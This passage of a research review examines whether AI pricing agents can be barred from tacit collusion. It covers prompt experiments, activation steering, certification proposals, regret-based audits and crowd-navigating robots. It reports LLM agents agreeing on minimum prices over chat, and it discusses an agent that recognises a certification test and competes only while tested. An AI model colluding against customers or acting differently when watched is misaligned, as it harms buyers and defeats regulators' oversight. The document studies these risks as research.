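Keppo and colleagues told some pairs of agents to be patient and others to care only about current profit. Those agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The researchers also paired a patient agent with a short-sighted one, and repeated the experiment with GPT-5-mini.

| Pair of agents | DeepSeek 32B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | $1.80 (+22%) | $2.31 (+57%) |
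| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 (+10%) | $2.00 (+36%) |
| Both short-sighted | $1.47 (about 0%) | $1.05 (−29%) |

The DeepSeek results fit the theory well. A single short-sighted seller removed about half of the price increase, though it didn't undercut as far as would have maximized its immediate profit. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient agent charged about $1.65 and the short-sighted one about $1.60. The most profitable immediate reply to $1.65 is about $1.55, but charging $1.60 lowers that round's profit by only about 1%.

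GPT-5-mini responded to the same instruction in the right direction but went much too far. At $1.05, each short-sighted seller earns about 2.3 a round. It could more than triple that immediately by charging $1.33 if its rival stayed at $1.05, so an agent that took its rival's price as given and cared only about today's profit would have raised its price. The patient pair also overshot, to $2.31, where each seller earns about 24. That is only slightly more than at the competitive price and much less than the 33.8 available at $1.92.

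In a separate test, Keppo and colleagues hid the rival's prices from one of two patient DeepSeek agents, which amounts to banning one seller from using that data. The average price was then 7% above the competitive level instead of 22%. With GPT-5-mini, it was still 42% above the competitive level.

Keppo and colleagues also report that collusion weakened as the number of sellers grew, but their percentages understate how much of it remained. Average prices were $2.00 with three patient DeepSeek sellers and $1.63 with four. With five, the lowest price at the end of a run averaged about $1.51. They compare all of these with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. But the competitive price falls as sellers are added, to $1.37 with three, according to Lee and Park, and by the same method to about $1.33 with four and $1.31 with five. Prices were therefore about 46%, 23% and 15% above the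 competitive price, not 36%, 11% and 3%.

### Told not to collude

Keppo and colleagues also told GPT-5-mini to avoid collusion, without saying how. Two patient agents then charged $1.04 on average instead of $2.31. They had stopped coordinating on high prices, but they now priced so low that each earned only about a tenth of what it would have earned at the competitive price. Customers would benefit, but a real firm that priced this way might not survive.

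When one of the two agents couldn't see its rival's prices, however, the average price under the same instruction was $1.44, only 2% below the competitive level. This may be because an agent can't keep undercutting a price it can't see. Keppo and colleagues ran each of these conditions only five times, so the difference needs checking.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper at a machine-learning conference, reports nearly the opposite result. Its main experiments used a much smaller DeepSeek model (7 billion parameters), with 20 runs per condition. The instruction against collusion told the agents to maximise long-run profit but to "avoid both intentional and tacit collusion with competitors".

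| What both sellers were told | Average price | Average profit per seller |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | $1.67 | 27.4 |
| Maximise profit, and collude | $1.78 | 29.5 |
| Maximise profit, and avoid collusion | $1.90 | 24.4 |
| The same, with Wikipedia's description of a cartel | $2.07 | 22.4 |
| The same, with a warning about penalties instead | $1.96 | 24.7 |
| *For comparison: competitive price* | $1.47 | 22.3 |
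| *For comparison: one owner of both sellers* | $1.92 | 33.8 |

Agents told to avoid collusion charged more than agents told to collude, and earned less. Their profits suggest that they did not collude, despite the higher prices. If both sellers had charged a steady $1.90, each would have earned about 33.7. They earned 24.4, so their prices must often have been far apart or far from $1.90. For example, if one seller charges $1.40 and the other $2.40, the average price is $1.90 but the average profit is only about 19.

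Successful collusion raises sellers' profits by raising prices. Here customers paid more but the sellers earned less, which suggests the longer instructions confused the model. The position paper reaches the same conclusion.

Other results support this explanation. With no competitor, the small model earned about 72% of the highest possible profit. It earned 88% when told to maximise sales instead. Results from a model that prices this poorly on its own are weak evidence about whether models obey a ban on coordination. According to Garra, Fish and colleagues guarded against this problem by first testing each candidate model as a monopolist. Keppo and colleagues' larger DeepSeek model also passed such a test.

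The strongest evidence comes from giving the same anti-collusion instructions to GPT-5.4. Its average price was $1.55 when told only to maximise profit and $1.47 when also told to avoid collusion. Adding a description of a cartel or a warning about penalties made no further difference. GPT-5.4 apparently could interpret the instruction and calculate a competitive price, at least in this market.

### Why the results conflict

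The small DeepSeek model and GPT-5.4 had the same instructions, so the difference between them must come mainly from the models. But a more capable model doesn't guarantee a competitive price. GPT-5-mini is presumably far more capable than a 7-billion-parameter model, yet its price went to nearly $1. Its instructions were worded differently, so we can't tell how much of the gap between it and GPT-5.4 comes from the model.

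Wording matters within a single model too, as the profit and undercutting prompts show, but a phrase that changes one model's prices may not change another's. Planted notes about price wars raised GPT-4's prices substantially. When the small DeepSeek model's instructions suggested cooperating with the competitor and warned that undercutting could start a price war, its average price was $1.66, almost the same as without that wording.

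The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. Several of these studies report how far profits have risen from the competitive level towards the level a single owner would reach. Telling the small model to avoid collusion seems to work by that measure, which falls from 44% to 19%, but backfires when judged by price. GPT-5-mini's price of $1.04 looks like a great success if we ask only whether customers pay too much, but like a failure if we ask whether each seller chose a good price given its rival's. A study of compliance needs to report both prices and profits, and ideally each agent's regret.

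### Warnings, penalties and a new competitor

An owner or regulator can also warn agents that someone is watching. In experiments with the small DeepSeek model, the average price fell from $1.67 to $1.57 when the instructions said the government was monitoring both the model's behaviour and its thoughts, but was $1.72 when they mentioned only its thoughts. These averages varied too much between runs to support firm conclusions.

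Garra compared three measures using DeepSeek-V3.1, with seven runs for each combination of measure and prompt:

- **A warning.** The instructions said that a regulator was monitoring the market and that sustained high prices might lead to penalties.
- **Expected damages.** A program estimated the chance of detection, mainly from how high prices had been over the past 25 rounds. It multiplied this chance by a measure of how much the seller had recently overcharged, and deducted the result from the seller's profit.
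- **A random entrant.** A third seller joined the market and charged a random price between about $1.43 and $1.52.

| Measure | Price with profit prompt | Price with undercutting prompt | Competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.73 | $1.40 | $1.47 |
| Warning | $1.58 | $1.45 | $1.47 |
| Expected damages | $1.51 | $1.43 | $1.47 |
| Random entrant | $1.33 | $1.29 | $1.39 |

The warning reduced the price under the profit prompt, but six of the seven runs still ended above the competitive level. Three runs ended above it with expected damages, and none did with the random entrant, although prices fell below the level expected under competition. The entrant also took some of the customers, so its effect includes ordinary competition as well as any disruption of coordination.

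Kaplow proposes penalising high prices without regulating how firms reason. The result for expected damages shows that such a penalty can change an agent's prices even if the agent doesn't anticipate the court's response, which had seemed necessary. Garra's agents knew nothing about the penalty, and their notes contained no clear sign that they had noticed it. They saw only that high prices brought in less profit than before. However, the penalty must arrive quickly enough to show up in the agent's results, and antitrust damages usually arrive years later.

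The penalty also worked better than its size would suggest. By Garra's formula, coordinating was still more profitable than competing, since two sellers who both held a price of $1.65 would have kept about 27 each after the deduction, compared with 22.3 at the competitive price. The agents may have cut their prices in response to low profits, without working out what they could have earned by coordinating.

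Fines had much less effect in the experiments with the small DeepSeek model, where another copy of the model set them under instructions to fine the firms as little as possible. The fines took about 4% of the firms' profits, and the average price fell only from $1.67 to $1.64. Garra's deductions were about as large, at 5% of profits in the last 50 rounds with the profit prompt. But they followed a fixed formula and rose steeply with the overcharge, so an agent could learn from experience that a lower price would reduce them. The models also differed, and no one has tried both kinds of penalty on the same model.

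### When the boss wants higher prices

A firm that tells its agent not to collude will usually also tell it to make money. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when these instructions conflict. Five sellers and five buyers, all language-model agents, traded metal over 30 rounds. Each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, which makes $90 the competitive price. Unlike the agents in the pricing experiments, the sellers could send one another messages.

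| What the sellers were told | Average trade price |
|---|---|
| Maximise profit | $90.52 |
| The same, with a warning that colluding would cost them their licences | $86.24 |
| The same, with a message from the boss demanding healthy margins | $96.26 |
| Both the warning and the boss's message | $96.16 |

On its own, the warning lowered prices. When the boss threatened to decommission sellers with poor margins, the warning made almost no difference. The boss also said that management was tracking the average price of each seller's trades, so a seller had a reason to hold out for a high price even without coordinating. Sellers under pressure from the boss didn't clearly earn more in total. Still, a ban in an agent's instructions may have little effect if the same instructions strongly reward what it forbids.

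Agents that can talk may also organise a cartel without encouragement. *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, a blog post, describes a simulated auction in which agents were told only to maximise their profit and had an optional chat channel. Models from every major developer used the channel to agree on minimum prices. One seller proposed that they all ask 63 in the next round, with "no undercutting". An ordinary ban on communication would cover this case if someone could find the messages.

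### Changing the model instead of its instructions

The small DeepSeek model did reach roughly the competitive price when researchers altered its *activations*, the numbers that a model computes internally as it produces each word. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* describes the method, known as activation steering:

1. The researchers took ten ordinary runs and replayed them from every round, to estimate how each choice changed the sellers' later profits.
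2. They picked out the 50 choices that most increased these profits and the 50 that most reduced them.
3. They averaged the model's activations while it was reasoning about each group of choices, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference gave them a direction that separates collusive from competitive behaviour.
4. While the model was setting prices in new runs, they pushed its activations in the competitive direction.

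At the strongest setting, the average price was $1.49 and profits were almost exactly competitive. An equally strong push in the opposite direction gave an average price of $1.77 and the highest profits in any of the two-seller experiments with this model. The same set of examples also lowered average prices to between $1.48 and $1.57 in four models from another family, Qwen3, ranging from 4 to 32 billion parameters.

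Unlike the failed instructions, steering lowered prices without making the sellers price erratically. But it worked less well when only some sellers were steered, and steering one seller out of three had no reliable effect. When the researchers made all prices about ten times larger, stronger steering still reduced profits, but its effect on prices was no longer statistically clear.

What the steering removed is also uncertain. The researchers chose their examples by the profits that followed, not by whether the model had considered its rival's response, so the direction they found might represent concern about retaliation, a general preference for high prices, or both. A steered agent may therefore charge a competitive price while still considering its rival's reactions.

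### The instruction nobody gave

These experiments directly tested instructions not to collude and instructions to be short-sighted. None told an agent to ignore how its rivals would react, which is the order in Breyer's question. Some prompts instead encouraged the small DeepSeek model to consider those reactions. One warned that undercutting could start a price war, and another explicitly required the model to consider how its choices would affect its rival's later ones. The second prompt was used in a version of the game that replaced words such as "price" and "profit" with letters, and the model priced even more erratically in that version.

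The three instructions require different things. An agent told not to collude has to decide what counts as collusion, and GPT-5-mini seems to have treated almost any profit as suspect. An agent told to be short-sighted can still consider reactions within its planning horizon. An agent told to ignore reactions may plan years ahead, but must treat its rivals' prices as unaffected by its own.

In this market, agents told to be short-sighted and agents told to ignore reactions should charge the same price, because both sellers set their prices at the same time and neither can respond until the next round. An agent that expects its rival to charge $1.80 should charge about $1.61 under either instruction. As the two sellers adjust to each other, their prices should fall towards $1.47. The short-sighted DeepSeek pair's average of $1.47 is therefore the closest thing to evidence that a language model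 can follow a fixed-forecast ban. To distinguish the effects of the two instructions, researchers would need a market in which a rival can respond within the round. There, only the short-sighted agent would still have a reason to keep its price high.

No one in these studies trained a model to follow the ban either. Steering adjusts a finished model while it runs, and the other methods change its instructions or its market. The position paper suggests that further training might produce more lasting competitive behaviour, but would need much more data and could affect unrelated abilities. Rewarding competitive prices could also teach an agent to charge $1.47 in the simulated market without teaching it to disregard its rivals. It might then price badly, or collude, in markets where the competitive price was different.

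## How could an outsider check that an agent complies?

A regulator who asks whether firm A's pricing agent ignores firm B's responses could be asking about the agent's conduct or its reasoning. The agent complies in its conduct if it sets the prices that an agent ignoring those responses would set. Complying in its reasoning is a stricter requirement, because the agent must not consider the responses at all, even if considering them would lead it to the same price. Outsiders could use four kinds of check, most of which can test only conduct.

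| Check | What the outsider examines | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the program | Code or stored numbers | The exact pricing rule, if the program is simple | Why anyone chose that rule |
| Querying it | The prices it sets in invented situations | How it responds in those situations | How it responds in all the others |
| Auditing its data | Prices and sales from real use | Whether it priced well against what rivals actually did | Its true costs, and what it would do another time |
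| Looking inside | The internal activity of a neural network | Which patterns affect the price | Whether other patterns do the same job |

### Reading the program

Harrington calls reading a program without running it *static testing*. This can work for a Q-learning program because an inspector can read the program's prices off its Q-table. If A and B choose between 5.50 and 4, and A's program remembers only the last period, the inspector has four pairs of past prices to look up. The table in this section shows what four different programs would charge. The first program can choose any price, and the other three choose between 5.50 and 4.

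| Last period's prices | Takes B's price as given | Punishes for one period | Punishes until both prices are high again | Copies B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 5.50, B 5.50 | 4.375 | 5.50 | 5.50 | 5.50 |
| A 5.50, B 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A 4, B 5.50 | 4.375 | 4 | 4 | 5.50 |
| A 4, B 4 | 4 | 5.50 | 4 | 4 |

The two punishing programs are easy to recognise because their prices depend on A's own previous price, which a program that took B's price as given would have no reason to use. The copying program is harder to judge because, like the first program's, its price rises and falls with B's.

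Real programs are much larger. If each firm could choose among a hundred prices, the same kind of table would hold a million numbers. A deep neural network has no such table, and an examiner could learn little from its stored numbers about how it will price. Harrington therefore doubts that static testing will often work in practice. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, add that expert review is expensive and could expose a developer's trade secrets.

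### Querying the program

In *dynamic testing*, an inspector feeds a program various situations and records the prices it sets. The inspector doesn't need to understand the program's internal workings, so the method also suits neural networks. Sethi illustrates it with an agent that learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still went to the far end, though it had seemed to be seeking the coin. Sethi would run an isolated copy of a pricing program in a simulated market to see whether it rewards high prices and punishes low ones. Calvano and his colleagues did this when they forced one of their programs to undercut the other.

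An inspector can test a program in only a tiny share of the situations it could face. A program with ten inputs that can each take ten values has ten billion possible situations. Harrington suggests varying only the rivals' prices, under a representative sample of cost and demand conditions. This makes the task manageable, but Hartline and colleagues object that a program may meet very different conditions in real use. A firm could also hide collusion in situations the inspector is unlikely to test, much as Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests.

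An inspector who varies only rivals' prices can also miss a program that infers rivals' price cuts from its own sales. If A's program worked this way, it would not respond when the inspector changed B's price. If the inspector instead lowered A's sales at 5.50 from 4.5 units to 3, the program would cut its price to 4. That cut could be innocent, because 4 would also be A's best price if B had stayed at 5.50 and customers had wanted 1.5 fewer units.

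A program that keeps learning may have changed since the period that aroused suspicion. Harrington thinks the properties that matter may be fairly stable even while the program adjusts its prices. He also suggests that firms have their programs test themselves regularly, so that managers know whether they are complying.

For pricing software that many firms share, Sethi proposes checking whether subscribers' average price rises as more firms subscribe. This test requires no access to the program. However, growing demand could produce the same pattern if it both raised prices and made firms more likely to subscribe.

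### Certifying an agent before it sets prices

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* would make firms show, before they use a reasoning agent to set prices, that it behaves competitively in realistic tests. The position paper doesn't design a full certification, but it sets out several requirements:

- Examiners keep the tests off the public internet and replace them often, so that developers can't train a model to pass them.
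- They judge the agent by its prices and profits, and require sensible pricing near the competitive level. An agent that avoids high profits only by pricing badly would fail.
- They pair the agent with copies of itself and with other agents known to collude or compete.
- The certificate covers one fixed set of instructions. A firm that adds instructions, retrains the model or alters its activations loses the certificate.

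A certificate could cover either one product in one region or a model's use in many markets. Broad certificates would be cheaper, but they rely more on the agent behaving the same way in markets where nobody tested it.

Critics could object that simple test markets lack the changing demand, differing costs and new competitors of real ones. According to the position paper, this objection would rule out learning from any simulation, and real markets also have features, such as stable sets of competitors, that make collusion easier. This is a good defence of simulations as evidence that agents can collude, but it is less helpful for certification. If real markets make collusion easier, an agent that competes in the test may still collude once deployed.

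An agent might also recognise the test and compete only during the test. The position paper compares this to the Volkswagen case, although an agent could do it without anyone at the firm planning it.

Examiners could test the fixed-forecast ban more directly by changing only what they tell the agent about its rival's responses. In one run, they might tell A's agent that B will charge 5.50 for the next ten periods no matter what. In another, they would say B will charge 5.50 until somebody undercuts it and 4 after that. An agent that obeyed the ban and expected B to charge 5.50 in both runs would charge 4.375 in both. An agent that charged 4.375 in the first run and 5.50 in the second would be responding to the threat. But identical prices wouldn't prove that the agent had ignored the threat, since it might have considered the threat and decided B was bluffing.

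### Auditing the data

Hartline, Long and Zhang propose a statistical test that uses records of a program's prices and sales. They treat a seller as competing if its prices are close to the most profitable ones, given what its rivals and customers actually did. The test measures the gap in profit as regret, holding rivals' prices fixed, as the fixed-forecast ban does. Hartline, Long and Zhang reject policy regret, which accounts for how rivals would have reacted, because a seller can do well by that measure while keeping its price high for fear of retaliation.

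They distinguish two kinds of regret:

- **Best-in-hindsight regret** is how much more the seller would have earned by charging the best single price throughout.
- **Calibrated regret** is how much more it would have earned by replacing each price it used with the best alternative, everywhere it used that price.

For a seller that always charges the same price, the two are equal. They can differ when a seller charges different prices to different buyers, as in an example from Hartline and colleagues. Two sellers have costs of 0.10 and 0.20, and each buyer values each product at a random amount between 0 and 1. The competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. Seller 2 charges 0.66. Seller 1 can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.50 or less, and charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66.

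| Seller 1's prices | Average profit per buyer |
|---|---|
| 0.30 for low-value buyers, 0.66 for the rest | 0.178 |
| The best single price, about 0.52, for everyone | 0.177 |
| 0.30 for low-value buyers, 0.60 for the rest | 0.191 |

Seller 1 has no best-in-hindsight regret because no single price would have earned it more. Its gains from recognising low-value buyers offset its losses from overcharging the others. Calibrated regret reveals the overcharging because it is measured separately for the 0.66 price.

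Calibrated regret also avoids penalising sellers just because their prices move together. Hotels in a business district may all charge more on weekdays because they know demand is higher then. The test checks only whether each hotel's weekday price was good for weekdays.

### How the audit works

The audit has four steps:

1. In every round, the seller's program chooses its price at random from a set of probabilities. It records those probabilities, the price it drew and the resulting sales.
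2. The auditor estimates what the seller would have sold at other prices. For each round, the auditor divides the sales by the probability of the price that the program drew, and enters zero for every other price.
3. The auditor calculates the calibrated regret for every cost the seller might plausibly have, and keeps the lowest result.
4. The auditor adds a margin for error, which is larger if the program rarely tried some prices. The seller passes if the total is no more than twice a target set in advance.

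The second step gives the right answer on average. Suppose B always charges 5.50, and A charges 5.50 with 90% probability and 4 with 10% probability. When A charges 4, it sells 7.5 units, and the auditor enters 7.5 ÷ 0.1 = 75. The auditor enters zero for that price in the other 90% of periods, so the average is the correct 7.5. If each unit costs A 1, charging 4 would have earned it 22.50 instead of 20.25 in each period when it charged 5.50, so its regret is about 2.03 a period. The auditor can work this out without seeing B's prices or A's code.

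The auditor can learn about demand from A's own price changes and needs only a plausible range for A's costs, unlike a court setting A's price.

The original version requires a program to give every possible price some chance of being chosen. Hartline and colleagues show that a firm can make a good program do this by having it pick a price completely at random in a small share of rounds. Random pricing lowers the firm's profit, but using less of it means the auditor needs much more data.

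The audit can require an enormous number of rounds. Suppose a seller has ten possible prices and uses each at least 0.5% of the time, and the target regret is 5% of the highest price. For 95% confidence, the formula requires about 27 billion rounds, or about 850 years if the program changes its price every second. The formula allows for the worst case, so a better analysis might require far fewer rounds. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, acknowledge the problem and consider the audit most suitable for online markets with very frequent sales.

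### What a pass shows

A seller that passes has priced close to the best it could against its rivals' actual prices, assuming some plausible cost. If every seller's calibrated regret at its true cost shrinks to zero, no seller can gain by replacing any of its prices while the others keep theirs. In the market of firms A and B, only a price of 4 meets this condition.

The audit therefore also covers high prices without threats. Two programs that leave each other out of their demand estimates and settle at 5.50 would fail. Hartline and colleagues point out that a seller who draws prices at random to manipulate a learning rival would fail too. In effect, the audit requires sellers to price well, which the four bans on using or anticipating rivals' behaviour do not.

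A seller that is bad at pricing can also break that duty. Hartline and colleagues accept this because good pricing algorithms are easy to obtain and a firm that wants to make money has little reason to use a bad one. That is reasonable for a large online retailer but seems harsher for a small shop with an old program.

The choice of target also matters, because a firm loses very little profit by charging somewhat more than its best price. If A and B both charge p, each has a regret of 1.125 × (p − 4)² per period. If the regulator tolerates a regret of 0.18, which is 1% of a firm's profit at the competitive price, both firms can charge 4.40, or 10% above that price.

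A pass also covers only what the program did during the audit. Hartline and colleagues imagine a seller that flips a coin to choose between a collusive program and a competitive one. If the coin selects the competitive program, the seller passes, even if the auditor knows about the coin. They prove that no method can reliably determine from the records of one run how such a seller would do on average. They accept judging sellers by their conduct, which makes the audit a poor test of how an agent reasons.

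### Sellers that avoid some prices

The 2025 version drops the requirement that sellers try every price. For example, a shop that charges 2.99 may never have charged 3.00 and may not want to try it. The auditor now assumes the shop would have sold as much at the unused price as the data allow. Since customers don't buy more when a price rises, sales at 3.00 can't exceed sales at 2.99, so the shop can have missed at most one cent per sale by not charging 3.00.

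This assumption is much harsher when there are large gaps between a seller's prices. If A uses only 4 and 5.50 while B charges 5.50, the auditor must assume that A could have sold 7.5 units at a price of 5 and earned 30. In fact, A would have sold 5.5 and earned 22. A competitive seller may therefore fail the audit because it hasn't tried enough prices. Hartline and colleagues think the seller should have to provide the evidence. They also prove that any reliable audit would have to make an equally pessimistic assumption.

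### How a rival can exploit the weaker standard

Hartline, Wang and Zhang show that best-in-hindsight regret isn't good enough, even when no seller has special information about its customers. In their example, two sellers with no costs can charge 1, 2 or 3, and the competitive outcome is for both to charge 2. Seller 2 uses a common kind of learning program, which nearly always picks the price that would have earned the most so far. Seller 1 exploits this by charging 1 for 1,000 rounds and then 3 for 1,100 rounds.

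| Price seller 2 might have charged throughout | Profit while seller 1 charges 1 | Profit while seller 1 charges 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 385 | 874.5 | 1,259.5 |
| 2 | 300 | 1,353 | 1,653 |
| 3 | just under 385 | 1,270.5 | just under 1,655.5 |

At first, seller 2 charges a price of 1, which earns very slightly more than a price of 3. When seller 1 raises its price, a price of 2 becomes the most profitable reply. But the program adds up profits from the start, and a price of 2 did badly in the first phase, so the total for 3 stays ahead and seller 2 charges 3. The total for 2 would catch up after about 1,133 rounds, but seller 1 has stopped by then.

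Seller 2 earns about 1,655.5, compared with 1,617 if both had charged 2 throughout. Seller 1 earns about 2,644.5 instead of 2,583. Neither could have earned noticeably more with any single price, so both would pass an audit based on best-in-hindsight regret. But both have calibrated regret, because seller 1 would have earned more by charging 2 in the first phase, and seller 2 by charging 2 in the second.

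The harm in this example is small. Customers pay very low prices in the first phase, and over both phases they pay only about 2.4% more than under competition. The example proves that the weaker standard has a loophole, but not that firms could make much money from it.

### Passing with a higher cost

The stronger standard has a loophole too, because the auditor uses whichever plausible cost makes the seller look best. If A and B both charge 5.50, A passes even if its true cost is 1, as long as regulators think its cost could be 3.25.

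Hartline and colleagues tested whether this could happen when nobody lies to the program. They gave two simple Q-learning programs their true costs of 0.10 and 0.20 and ran them for a million rounds. The programs usually ended up charging 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The auditor's estimate of seller 1's regret was about 0.012 at its true cost, but only about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.30. With a limit of 0.006, the seller would fail if the auditor knew its cost, but pass if the auditor considered 0.30 plausible.

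This comparison leaves out the margin for error. Under the audit's formula, the margin for this seller would be about 150 at 95% confidence, because the seller's program tried some prices only about once in 1,900 rounds. The full audit would therefore have failed the seller for lack of data, whatever its cost. The simulation shows that the loophole is real, but also that the audit is far from practical.

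Hartline and colleagues recommend that regulators investigate what costs are reasonable in each market. They also suggest that companies selling pricing software could be required to log the costs clients enter. Logging would catch a program that fails to comply when given the true cost, but not a client who enters a false one. If B's program always charges its best price, A's manager can maximise A's profit by entering A's cost as 1.40 instead of 1. A's program then takes B's price as given and charges about 4.21, the same price a leader would charge. The program obeys the fixed-forecast ban even though the manager has done the strategic conditioning.

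### Looking inside

An outsider who wants to know how a neural network reasons has to study its internal activity. Researchers might look for a pattern of activations that tracks how A's agent expects B to respond, remove that pattern, and see whether the agent's price falls. Because damaging a model can also change its prices, they would need to check that the agent can still price well as a monopolist and predict B's next price. If the price fell and those abilities remained, that would be good evidence that the expected response had been keeping the price up.

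The steering experiments on the small DeepSeek model didn't isolate what the model expected its rival to do. The position paper also found that a model's stated reasoning isn't enough to show that it complies.

Finding that an agent represents its rival's plans wouldn't prove a violation. A fixed-forecast ban allows A's agent to expect B to charge 5.50 next month, so researchers would have to show that this expectation changes when the agent considers a different price of its own. A no-influence ban would allow even that change, because A may need to anticipate B's response when it orders stock. Researchers would have to show that the agent uses the expected response to choose its price.

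It would be even harder to show that an agent doesn't consider responses at all. A network may hold the same information in several places, so removing one pattern may leave others that have the same effect.

Internal evidence may be more useful for making other checks reliable. An agent might behave well only during tests, so the position paper suggests reading a model's activations to estimate whether it has recognised a test. Examiners could then steer the model towards treating the situation as real and see whether its prices change.

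## What can an agent no longer do if it ignores others' responses?

Even if a ban could be stated, trained and checked, obeying it would limit what the agent can do. The limit would be slight for tasks that barely involve other agents' responses, but some tasks are impossible without taking those responses into account. Robots that move through crowds are a useful first case because researchers have measured the difference that anticipating responses makes in a real crowd.

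### Moving among people

Suppose a robot has to pass two people who are walking towards it, side by side, along a corridor 2.4 metres wide. Each person takes up half a metre, which leaves three gaps of about 0.47 metres. The robot needs 0.6 metres. If it assumes that both people will keep to their paths, no gap is wide enough and it has to stop. But if each person would step seven centimetres aside when the robot approaches, it could go between them.

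Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described this failure in 2010 as the *freezing robot problem*. Trautman explains in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013) that once the surroundings become complex enough, the planning program rates every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes pointless manoeuvres. Better forecasts of each person's path don't solve this, since the robot in the corridor already has exact forecasts of where both people are heading. According to *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018), robots without a model of cooperation are prone to freezing even when they predict each individual's movements perfectly.

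Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this in a university cafeteria at lunchtime, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*. Their robot had to travel six metres through the crowd. If it came within a metre of someone and neither was managing to avoid the other, an operator stopped it and the run counted as unsafe. The researchers completed 488 runs, including some with a person steering the robot by remote control.

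| Planner | What it assumes | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Noncooperative, with detailed forecasts of where people are going | People's paths don't depend on the robot's | 63% of 126 |
| Cooperative, with simpler forecasts | People and the robot make room for each other | 28% of 89 |
| Cooperative, with detailed forecasts | People and the robot make room for each other | 19% of 108 |

The cooperative planners treat a combination of paths as unlikely if it brings any two people, or a person and the robot, too close together. The robot follows its own path in the most likely combination. The noncooperative planner, which in the researchers' words "believes itself invisible", rarely found a safe way through the middle and tended to creep along the walls, where it often got into trouble. The simpler cooperative planner was safer even though it had less information about where people were going.

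A fourth planner looked only half a second ahead and drove straight on, slowing down or stopping for anyone in its way. It was always safe, but it could not get through crowds with more than about 0.55 people per square metre. Above 0.8 people per square metre, where people stood almost shoulder to shoulder, the other planners failed consistently too.

An operator stayed within a few metres of the robot on every run, which probably affected how the crowd behaved. The robot also depended on people noticing it. Its first version was so inconspicuous that the researchers added camera arms, a tablet for a face and a sun hat.

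A fixed-forecast ban would rule out the cooperative planners because their forecast of the crowd depends on the robot's own path. A no-influence ban would probably rule them out too, since a path between two people is often worth taking only because the people will move.

Cars face a similar problem when they merge. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016), a car that treats a human driver as a moving obstacle merges behind, while one that expects the driver to brake merges ahead. The paper's planner also learned to back up slightly at a junction to get a human driver to go first, although nobody had programmed it to send signals. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, a later overview of this work, treats the car as a leader and the human as a follower, much like the slow and fast firms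 in the pricing example. Here too, the leader can gain at someone else's expense, since the driver who brakes may lose time. The driver who goes first at the junction, however, saves time.

Ten years later, many systems still plan without accounting for such reactions. *NavThinker* (2026) reports that many robots for crowded places still predict people's movements separately and then treat the predictions as fixed. *INTERACT* (2026) argues that fixed forecasts make self-driving cars too cautious, but also reports that on nuPlan, a standard benchmark, the strongest planners that consider other road users still assume those users will keep a constant velocity. Planners with more realistic models of reactions have not performed better on it.

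One likely reason is that a car replans many times a second, so it can adjust to others' reactions soon after they begin. Reactions are also hard to model. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) points out that the car needs a prediction to choose its plan, but the right prediction depends on which plan it chooses. The paper's planner handles this by simulating how others would react to each candidate plan.

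Samavi, Bhutani and colleagues (2025), in *Deploying SICNav in the Field*, report nearly 7 km of autonomous travel outside the laboratory, both indoors and outdoors, with a planner that models how people respond to the robot. Ignoring responses seems to hurt performance a lot in dense crowds and tight merges, but only a little on much of the road.

### When the response is the purpose

An LCDT agent would have no reason to warn or teach anyone, just as it has no reason to ask someone to open a door. A warning works only if someone heeds it, and a lesson works only if the student learns from it. The agent would also make poor offers in a negotiation, because a seller who assumes that the buyer's answer doesn't depend on the price will ask for as much as possible.

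*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) uses a bargaining game to measure what agents lose by ignoring each other's responses. Two language-model agents repeatedly divide ten coins. In each round, every coin is worth 10 to one agent and 1 to the other, and each agent has the higher value about half the time. They exchange messages and then say how many coins they want. If both always demand all ten, they get five each, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, so each agent averages 27.5 per round. If they always give all ten to the agent who values them more, each averages 50.

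Agents trained to maximise their own reward without regard to each other's learning described their situations honestly and then demanded every coin. Agents trained this way averaged 29.0, and adding a term that accounts for how the other agent will respond raised the average to 41.3. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each agent does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate, the same change raised the average from 1.0 to 2.96.

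Training agents to be generous, by maximising the two players' combined reward, was not a good substitute for learning awareness. Generous agents averaged 49.9 with each other but only 17.5 against greedy agents, who earned 50.6. Learning-aware agents averaged 26.2 against greedy ones because they stopped giving way. However, two of the eight learning-aware training runs still produced greedy agents.

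### Accounting for how others learn

The idea behind that extra term goes back to LOLA, short for "learning with opponent-learning awareness". Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, compared it with *naive* learning. Both kinds of learner gradually adjust a strategy to raise a payoff, but they calculate the payoff differently:

- Naive learner: payoff of (my strategy, the other's current strategy).
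- LOLA learner: payoff of (my strategy, the other's strategy after its next learning step).

The other agent's next step depends on what the LOLA learner does now, so the learner can choose a strategy partly to influence what the other agent learns.

In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, each player loses 1 per round if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. Two naive learners lost 1.99 each, and two LOLA learners lost 1.04 each. When a LOLA learner played a naive one, the LOLA learner lost 1.28 and the naive learner lost 1.54. So the naive learner also did better against a LOLA learner than against another naive learner.

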